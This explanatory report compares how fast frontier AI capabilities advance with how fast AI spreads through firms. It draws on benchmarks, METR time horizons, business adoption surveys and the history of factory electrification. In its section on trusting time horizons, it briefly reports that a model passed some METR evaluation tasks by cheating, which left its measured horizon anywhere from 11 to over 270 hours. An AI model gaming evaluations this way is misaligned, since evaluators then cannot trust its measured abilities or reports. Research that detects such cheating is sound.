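# Vertical and horizontal acceleration of AI: how fast capabilities advance and how widely they spread through the economy

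## What are vertical and horizontal acceleration?

Vertical and horizontal acceleration are two ways the advance of artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up. Vertical acceleration is a faster rise in what the most capable AI systems can do. Horizontal acceleration is a faster spread of existing AI capability across firms, industries, occupations and tasks.

A developer takes a vertical step when it builds the first model that can turn a shoebox of receipts into a correct tax return. A horizontal step occurs if, after that model has been on sale for a year, the accountants in a small town start using it one after another. The model is no better than it was, but it is used for more tax returns.

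The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. It includes systems that their developers have not released, so it can advance a long way before anyone outside a laboratory notices a difference at work. Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of an existing technology through an economy.

Strictly speaking, acceleration means that progress gets faster, not just that it continues. If an extra 5% of firms adopt AI every year, AI is spreading at a steady speed. If the yearly gain rises from 5 percentage points to 10, that is horizontal acceleration. A country where almost no firms use AI has far more room for this than one where nearly all already do. Vertical acceleration likewise means that frontier capabilities advance at an increasing speed, but that speed is harder to measure because capability has no natural unit like "share of firms".

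AI capabilities can advance quickly while spreading slowly through the economy, and some economists expect this. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They say five assumptions would all have to hold for such growth, the first of which is fast, economy-wide automation. Their position would seem contradictory without the distinction between vertical and horizontal acceleration.

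### Where the terms come from

The terms have no settled source. The closest precedent is a distinction that the investor Peter Thiel drew in *Zero to One*, a 2014 book about start-up companies. Thiel defines vertical progress as doing new things, or going from 0 to 1, and horizontal progress as copying things that work, or going from 1 to n. Starting with one typewriter and building a hundred similar ones is horizontal progress, while developing a word processor from it is vertical progress.

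Thiel had already taught the idea in a Stanford course, which Masters (2012) wrote up in *Notes Essays*. The notes describe horizontal progress as roughly globalisation (China copying the cars, cities and railways of richer countries) and vertical progress as technology. They also warn against treating the two as a strict either/or, because horizontal progress can stall without vertical progress. For example, if it would be an environmental catastrophe for everyone to own a car, then only a new invention would allow car ownership to keep spreading.

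Thiel's contrast needs some adjusting to fit AI. His "0 to 1" is a leap to something that did not exist before, but smaller improvements in AI also count as vertical progress, such as a model completing 80% of a set of tasks when its predecessor completed 70%. Thiel also treats copying as the easy part, which is reasonable for typewriters because building the hundredth is much like building the second. Copying AI software costs next to nothing, but even the hundredth firm to adopt a model has its own records, rules and staff, and may have to rearrange all of them before the model is useful, so horizontal progress could turn out to be harder than vertical progress.

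Business writers use the same two words differently. To them, "horizontal AI" is a general tool such as a chatbot, and "vertical AI" is a system built for one industry. Wiles, in *Why the Promise of AI Is Real, but Potential Yet Unrealized* (2026), criticises companies for confusing easily deployed horizontal tools with the specialised vertical systems that get results. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Future Isn't Horizontal* and DCO's *The Rise of Vertical AI* also use "vertical" in this sense. In this report's terms, a power company that buys a "vertical AI" product based on last year's model is taking a horizontal step, because it is spreading existing capabilities through the economy.

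Vertical and horizontal integration describe who owns what, not how good AI is or how many people use it. A vertically integrated AI company owns several stages of its supply chain, such as the data centres, the models and the apps. Horizontal integration means joining up with rivals at the same stage.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* comes closer to this distinction. It examines the falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms have an "access effect", since more developers can afford to train a model of that level, and a "performance effect", since every developer gets a better model for the same money. Falling costs can therefore advance capabilities and spread them at the same time, and the biggest spenders may keep their lead as other developers gain capabilities. However, the paper uses "diffusion"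 to mean spread among developers who train models, which excludes users such as the accountants in the small town.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known attempt to break this process into stages, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate AI methods (invention), applications (innovation) and adoption (diffusion), which they say move on different timescales.

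The legal scholar Paul Ohm (2026) gives an example in *The New "Normal"*. Creating the next version of a large language model (a system that can write and answer questions after being trained on huge amounts of text) is invention. Using that model to power a better legal research tool is innovation. Getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

A later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides the process into more stages. It splits development into models and products, and diffusion into what individuals can do alone, such as learning to use a tool, and changes to organisations and laws that often need collective action. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example and a measure for each stage. The last column of the table below adds the direction, vertical or horizontal.

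| Stage | Example | How to measure it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standardised tests of models) | Vertical |
| Innovation: products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare work with and without the tool | Mostly horizontal |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Horizontal |
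| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Horizontal |

The last example comes from a conversation that O'Reilly wrote up, in which Narayanan imagines developers generating software on the spot for one team or even one person. Today, thousands of clients adapt their work to fit the same program. Narayanan expects this change to take decades, for reasons that have little to do with how fast the models improve.

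Invention is vertical and diffusion is horizontal, but the stage between them, product development, can be either. A legal research tool that packages an existing model is horizontal because it makes existing capabilities available to lawyers without advancing the frontier. But a model combined with a search engine, a memory and a way to check its own output may manage tasks that no system could do before. That is vertical, even if the underlying model hasn't changed. A workable test is whether any existing system could already do the task.

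Later stages also affect earlier ones. Narayanan argues that adoption limits the speed of innovation, because AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, which it can only do where people put it to work. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. The argument fits driving, where most of the difficulty comes from the oddities of real roads, much better than it fits chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. How far vertical acceleration depends on horizontal acceleration probably varies with how much a system can practise without being deployed.

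These works use the word "diffusion" differently. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the original essay, lists four steps and uses "diffusion" only for the last, the changes to processes, organisations, laws and norms that support adoption. In the O'Reilly conversation, Narayanan calls that last step "adaptation" and uses "diffusion" for the step before it. The safest sense is the broad one, which covers the whole spread of a technology.

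One can accept the stages and still reject the forecast that comes with them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is therefore continuous with earlier technologies. This seems fair, because a list of stages doesn't show how long each one lasts. In work on innovation policy, *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) recommends a similar division, with separate measures for a capability's creation, commercial availability and actual use.

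### Adoption and depth of use

The horizontal direction has two parts, adoption and depth of use. Adoption is a firm's or worker's decision to use a technology, and depth of use is how much of their work adopters then do with it. Under a loose enough survey definition, an insurer counts as an adopter whether one employee occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up an email or its whole claims department runs on AI.

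Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". A developer can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but for Narayanan and Kapoor, diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. In a survey they cite, a majority of American doctors reported using AI, but that included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

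Their most striking example is how few people who had adopted AI were using its best models, called reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In 2025, almost a year after these models came out, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and under 7% of paying users used one on a given day. Narayanan, speaking to O'Reilly, credits these numbers to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

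Narayanan takes this as proof that the real bottleneck is people changing their workflows and learning new skills. But when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switcher that picks the model automatically, the use of reasoning models rose dramatically, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, and nobody had to retrain. A good part of the barrier was apparently that people didn't bother to open a menu, so shallow use, though real, doesn't always come from old workflows or missing skills.

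### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the pieces fit together. The share of all working hours that AI saves is the product of three numbers:

*hours saved = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours they use it for × share of that time it saves*

Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 4,000 hours. If 20 of them use AI for 10% of their work, or four hours each, the group does 80 hours of AI-assisted work. If AI saves a quarter of that time, the group saves 20 hours, or 0.5% of the total.

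If a better model saves half the time on AI-assisted work instead of a quarter, and nothing else changes, the group saves 40 hours, or 1%. If instead the model stays the same and the number of users rises from 20 to 80, AI-assisted work rises to 320 hours, and the group saves a quarter of that, 80 hours or 2%.

Doubling any one of the three numbers doubles the result. The second change has a bigger effect only because it multiplies the number of users by four, while the first multiplies the time saved by two, so the example doesn't show that spread matters more than capability. From these starting points, the number of users can rise at most fivefold and the time saved at most fourfold, but the share of hours, or depth of use, can rise tenfold. A survey that only counts adopters would miss any growth in depth of use.

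Narayanan applies the same calculation to estimates that about 40% of American adults used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code), but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saves a quarter of the hours in which people use it. This assumes that people turn the saved hours into useful output.

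The calculation wrongly treats the three numbers as independent. A better system also makes more tasks worth doing with AI. Suppose the improved model saves half the time, and the same 20 workers now find it good enough for eight hours of their week instead of four. They save 80 hours, or 2%, which matches the result of quadrupling the number of users, but with no new adopters. The cause is vertical acceleration, but half of the effect shows up as deeper use.

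The people who adopt AI first are probably the ones whose work suits it best, so later adopters may save less time. If the next 60 workers save only 10% of their AI-assisted time, going from 20 users to 80 raises the total saving to 44 hours, or 1.1%, rather than the 2% it would reach if they saved as much as the first 20.

One of the main disputes in the field is how closely AI's capabilities and its spread are linked. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. On their view, regulators, liability and slow-moving organisations would limit the spread of AI however good the models get. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this position and an opposing one, which it traces to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. On the opposing view, sufficiently capable systems could adapt themselves to an organisation,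 clear their own deployment bottlenecks and learn on the job, so a large enough vertical gain would bring horizontal gains with it.

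## How fast is AI improving, and how fast is it spreading?

The length of software tasks that AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, according to the best-known measure of frontier capability. The share of large American firms using AI rose from about 30% to about 41% between February and October 2026, according to the US government's business survey. These two figures measure very different things, and each would change a lot with a different counting method, so the spread may not be as slow relative to the improvement as it looks.

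### What benchmarks capture

Benchmarks rank models of the same generation fairly well, but they are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, because every model scores close to zero at first and close to 100% later, and progress barely changes the scores at either end.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled this problem by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that scores follow a simple rule:

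*score = σ(α × (C − D))*

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, and models two, three and four units more capable score 88%, 95% and 98%. Capability rises by the same amount each time, but the score rises by 23 points, then 15, then 7, then 3, so someone watching only the score would think progress was coming to a stop.

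Ho and colleagues fitted this rule to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models with no benchmarks in common. They found that the frontier improved almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better than the rule predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images.

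They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability with about a sixth of the computing power after one year and a thirty-sixth after two. This doesn't make models six times as capable, but it lowers training costs, which can help both to advance capabilities and to spread AI through the economy.

Epoch AI, the research group where several of these researchers work, now publishes the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with different units. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

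The most direct evidence on whether progress on this index has sped up comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Even the bottom of that range would be vertical acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

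ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly models can reach the top score on a benchmark. It places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so the adapted setup added almost 30 points. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so the choice of setup determines which company is ahead. By any of these scores, the climb took eight months. A model going from 1% to 70% crosses the steep middle of the S-curve, where scores move fastest, so the climb does not represent a seventyfold or hundredfold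 gain in capability.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known measure is expressed in time rather than percentages. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a large set of software tasks and runs the model on the same tasks, recording whether it succeeds on each. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

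A horizon of one week means that a model succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a person a week. It doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for a week, or that it can do any job that takes a person that long. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

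When METR introduced the measure in early 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

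A rough calculation supports the new doubling time. Going from 2 hours 17 minutes to a 40-hour week is an increase of about 17.5 times, or just over four doublings. The two measurements are 15 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

Whether AI progress counts as vertical acceleration can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities rose by a steady 0.55 units a year, which their formula converts into a time horizon that multiplies by about 7.6 every year. The same progress is therefore linear in capability units but exponential in hours. A shrinking doubling time would count as acceleration on both scales, and it seems to have shrunk by about half, so vertical acceleration has probably occurred.

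#### How far to trust the time horizon

The exact horizons are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set take people 16 hours or longer, so the strongest models' results depended on a handful of tasks. METR's new set includes much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate the human time for most of them instead of measuring it.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol passed some of METR's tasks by cheating. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. This range is wider than the whole improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and METR regarded none of the three estimates as robust.

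In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models mastered more of the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

The growth rate is much less uncertain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. An error as large as the normal difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the number of doublings unchanged. The result could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to faster people,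 an untested possibility that would make the long tasks look shorter than they are.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally difficult for an AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This doesn't explain the recent speed-up, because frontier systems had already passed the 30-minute mark by early 2025 and the doublings have come faster since then.

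#### Work that a computer can't mark

Most benchmark tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks. METR's update added some tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR placed one model's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had fallen clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for judgment.

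In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked it by the standard they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but a manager would have sent back all of their work. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models also fell short. However, Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 had become good enough to take it over.

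The writer and investor Ramez Naam makes the harshest comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which calculates time horizons from data that OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that pattern holds, the 3.6-month doubling describes tidy software tasks and overstates the pace on messy ones. But four months at one company is limited evidence for a trend, and employees may well give AI more awkward tasks as it improves, which would hold the measured horizon down.

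### Right once or right every time

A benchmark score usually records how often a model is right on a single try, but a business that wants to leave a job to AI cares whether it will be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

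The 544 questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers, all at Google, asked each question six times. From the answers, they calculated how often a model is right on one try and how often it would get all sixteen answers right if asked each of a group's four variants four times.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
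| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when all sixteen tries had to be correct. Part of the drop occurs because even rare errors accumulate over repeated tries. A model with a 97.8% chance of answering correctly on each independent try would get all sixteen right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does far better than that because it gets a few questions wrong almost every time and the rest right almost every time. Users can work around these errors more easily than random ones because they can learn which questions not to give it. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

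The test doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. The researchers kept only question groups in which at least three out of four people had solved the original, but a single person was still right only 91% of the time, less often than any of the top twelve models. The researchers also didn't ask people the same thing sixteen times. If people made random mistakes 9% of the time, they would get all sixteen right only about one time in five.

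The questions are also unusually hard for AI, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model on their panel got wrong. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. An office that works mainly with text would see fewer failures than these scores suggest, but one that reads scanned forms and floor plans might see many.

### What the Census Bureau asks

The Census Bureau publishes figures on AI adoption by American businesses every two weeks, based on its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It sends each round to about 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business receives the survey once every twelve weeks. Businesses report whether they used AI in the previous two weeks.

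Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, plotted the results by firm size up to the release of 22 October 2026, averaging six surveys at a time. AI was used by 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% of those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. The share was between 21% and 24% in every smaller size group, and was slightly higher for firms with one to four employees than for those with five to nine. Since the great majority of firms have fewer than 50 employees, the rate for all firms must be in the low twenties.

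These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones because the survey question changed. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions". A furniture maker whose bookkeeper drafted emails with a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the old question but would have to answer yes to the new one. Among the largest firms, the reported rate of AI use was about 12% in September 2025 under the old question and about 30% in February 2026 under the new one, but it's unknown exactly how much of that increase was growth in use.

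In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the same survey, based on the old question, in which AI use at large companies seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. Under the new question, the rate for large firms has risen steadily.

A second change came on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, the survey now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", and adds that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The October figures still use the old term, and the first results with the new one were due on 5 November. Some business owners who call a chatbot AI might hesitate to call it super intelligence, so the change could lower the reported rate even if AI use doesn't fall, though the reminder of the old name may prevent this. The survey has now had two changes within a year that could make its results harder to compare over time.

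The first break falls in the period where one would look for horizontal acceleration, but a rough comparison is still possible. Under the old question, the share of large firms using AI rose from about 5% in late 2023 to about 13% in September 2025, or a little over 4 percentage points a year. Under the new question, it rose almost 11 points in eight months, or about 16 a year. The new question is broader, which raises the numbers. If the wording explains the entire jump from 12% to 30%, the new question yields 2.5 times as many adopters, and the old pace would have been about 11 points a year on that basis. That is still well short of 16, so adoption by large firms probably did accelerate in 2026, although two short stretches of a noisy survey aren't enough to be sure.

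*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper (CES-WP-26-25R), found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function in late 2025 and early 2026, and that those firms had 32% of all employees, as reported in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. The employee share is higher because big employers adopt AI more often. It is not the share of workers who use AI, since a hospital with 5,000 staff adds all 5,000 to the total even if only its billing office has the software. Two thirds of the adopting firms used AI mainly to help with tasks that their staff already did.

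### Four other ways to count

Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, measures AI adoption from its customers' spending rather than by survey. It counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the adoption rate at 55.9% for September 2026, based on an index that covers more than 85,000 American businesses. The information sector, which includes software companies, has the highest rate, followed by finance. Construction, hotels and restaurants have the lowest, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

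This is more than half of the businesses that use Ramp, which FRED Blog overstates as more than half of "all businesses". Firms that have moved their expenses to a fairly new software platform are probably keener on new software in general, which would bias the figure upward. The payment data also miss free chatbots and AI features inside other programs, which biases the figure downward.

The consulting firm McKinsey gets the highest figure. It surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Of the respondents, 36% worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world economic output, but as Benaich points out, the result is still not a count of all firms.

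For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, most commonly to generate text. Larger and more productive firms used it more, and older firms less. American executives expected more from it than those in the other three countries did.

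Only 75% of the same executives expected their firms to be using AI in three years. If they are right, the share of firms using AI in these countries will rise just six percentage points, from 69% to 75%, by about 2029, and almost all further spread will have to come from firms that already use AI using it for more. They could easily be wrong, since few executives in 2022 would have predicted that adoption would reach 69%.

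### Why the rates run from a quarter to nine in ten

These surveys could all be correct because they define adoption differently. If a plumbing firm pays for ChatGPT every month but the owner last opened it three weeks ago, Ramp would count the firm as an adopter and the Census Bureau would not. The Census Bureau, but not Ramp, would count an architect's office where everyone uses a free chatbot daily.

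Firm size strongly affects measured adoption, partly because most surveys count a firm as an adopter if anyone in it uses AI for business. Suppose every employee had the same 1% chance of using AI, independently of everyone else. A firm with 10 employees would then have about a 10% chance of counting as an adopter, while a firm with 1,000 would almost certainly count as one, even though the expected use per worker is the same. This is a large part of why the adoption rate is so high in a survey full of billion-dollar companies.

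Firm size can't explain the whole gap, because even the Census Bureau's largest size class reports only 41%, less than half of McKinsey's rate. That class does include many companies with just a few hundred employees. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in who answers the surveys. A manager who agrees to fill in a consultancy's questionnaire about AI is likely to be interested in AI, and the executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* have a good view of their whole firm. A government form sent to over a million businesses will often reach someone who doesn't know how the marketing team uses AI.

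The time period each survey asks about probably matters little. The Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks, and any firm that uses AI "regularly", McKinsey's word, should have used it in that time. The survey dates don't explain the pattern either, since the 69% in *Firm Data on AI* is older than the Census Bureau's 41%.

Differences between surveys' estimates of adoption are less of a problem for measuring its speed than they look. A survey that always overstates adoption can still show whether it is rising, as long as the wording and sample stay the same. But the gap between the low Census figure from 2025 and the high McKinsey figure from 2026 is not evidence that adoption has surged.

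### Widespread but shallow

Asking firms whether they use AI doesn't measure how many of their workers use it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers directly for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a St. Louis Fed working paper. They ran a national online survey in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey listed the ten most important tasks for each worker's occupation, drawn from a government database, and asked which of these the worker regularly did, and then which of those they had used generative AI for.

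They conclude that AI adoption is "widespread but shallow". People use AI in a great many occupations and tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of the workers use it. For example, of ten analysts who write the same monthly report, perhaps four use AI to help write it.

In the paper, "shallow" refers to the six who don't use AI at all, not to low depth of use. These six are the easier opportunity because colleagues in the same job already use AI, which shows that it helps with their work.

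Adoption is highest in business, finance and computer occupations, and lowest in personal services and manual work. Economists have built several "exposure scores" to predict which jobs AI could affect. Bick and colleagues found that these account for between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers, for example, tend to use AI less than the scores predict.

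Chat logs from AI companies don't depend on people's memories, but they usually don't show what a person does for a living. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper both look like editors. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, even though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list it as a task.

*Firm Data on AI* found that over two thirds of the executives surveyed used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was just 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

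From that low base, it may be growing very fast. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's records of organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that a company buys and manages for its staff. The paper counts an organisation as an adopter from the week it gets an Enterprise workspace, and measures use by the number of messages, active users and output tokens, which are the fragments of words that a model generates.

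Total ChatGPT Enterprise output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that were already customers in June 2025, it grew about fourfold. If the total started at 100, it ended at 700, and existing customers accounted for 300 of the extra 600. A survey that only counts adopters would have missed about half of the growth.

A fourfold rise in nine months is a doubling every four and a half months, nearly as fast as METR's time horizon is doubling. That would surprise anyone who expects AI to spread slowly, but the evidence has several limits. The data cover one company's customers, and most of the researchers work or have worked for that company. The American public companies among the customers are also larger and more valuable than those that haven't signed up. Tokens measure how much the model writes rather than how much work gets done, so a new model that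 gives longer answers to the same questions would raise the count without helping anybody. Growth within an existing customer also combines more employees getting access with the same employees using it more.

### The two speeds side by side

The table sets the measures that have a start and an end point next to each other.

| Direction | Measure | Earlier value | Later value | What the number counts |
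|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | METR's time horizon at 50% success | 2 hours 17 minutes (August 2025) | About a work week (November 2026) | Human working time per software task |
| Vertical | Best ARC-AGI-3 score, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) | Performance on unfamiliar puzzles |
| Vertical | Computing power needed for the same capability | 6 units | About 1 unit a year later | Computation |
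| Horizontal | Census Bureau, firms with at least 250 employees | About 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) | Firms using AI in any business function |
| Horizontal | ChatGPT Enterprise output at existing customers | 1 unit (June 2025) | About 4 units (March 2026) | Text that the model generates |

No formula converts the capability measures in the top half of the table into the adoption measures in the bottom half. METR's time horizon is a length of time and adoption is a share of firms, so a doubling of the horizon from 20 hours to 40 doesn't equal any number of percentage points of adoption.

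Converting both measures into growth rates doesn't help much, because the adoption rate has an upper limit. The share of large firms that use AI can double only once more, from 41% to 82%, while a time horizon can keep doubling. Any comparison of doublings will eventually show adoption falling behind, even if every firm has adopted AI. Token use has no such limit, which is one reason the OpenAI data show much faster growth than the Census data.

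Hours of work saved would be the closest thing to a common unit. Using it would require measuring how much more time people in ordinary workplaces save when the time horizon doubles. METR's tasks can't be used to measure this because they are run without the colleagues, customers and half-remembered instructions that real work involves.

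## How long did earlier technologies take to spread?

In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories, and they took another 30 years to reach 78%. Hybrid corn went from 6% to 90% of Iowa's corn acreage in five years. These speeds vary too widely to give a standard for comparison with AI, but history shows why some technologies spread much faster than others.

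### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the usual comparison. In his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer," he asked why computers had done so little for productivity and looked for the answer in the history of electric power (a dynamo is a generator). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites his figure that only 3% of homes had electric lighting at the turn of the twentieth century, about 20 years after the invention of the light bulb.

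The design of the factories explains much of the delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine turned long steel shafts hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. According to History News Network, this system is also why factories had so many floors, stacked around the engine.

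The first factories to adopt electric motors replaced only the engine and kept the rest of their machinery. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement turned the old shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed for the people working at the looms.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, a system called group drive. They could then switch off one department while the others kept working, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so even the best case lowered total costs by less than 1%.

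The big gains came from unit drive, which put a separate motor on every machine. Manufacturers no longer had to line machines up along a shaft, so they could arrange them in the order of the work. Without shafts overhead, they could also install cranes and put up lighter buildings. Manufacturers who had switched to electric drive often reported that output rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce, according to a 1901 summary by the engineer F. B. Crocker. Those with disappointing results probably reported them less often, but even a third of that gain would be far more than the saving on coal.

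In hindsight, putting a motor on each machine is the obvious design, as Newport remarks in *On the Dynamo and Email*. By 1904, according to Devine, most observers already expected this design, called unit drive, to prevail for nearly all large tools, yet group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

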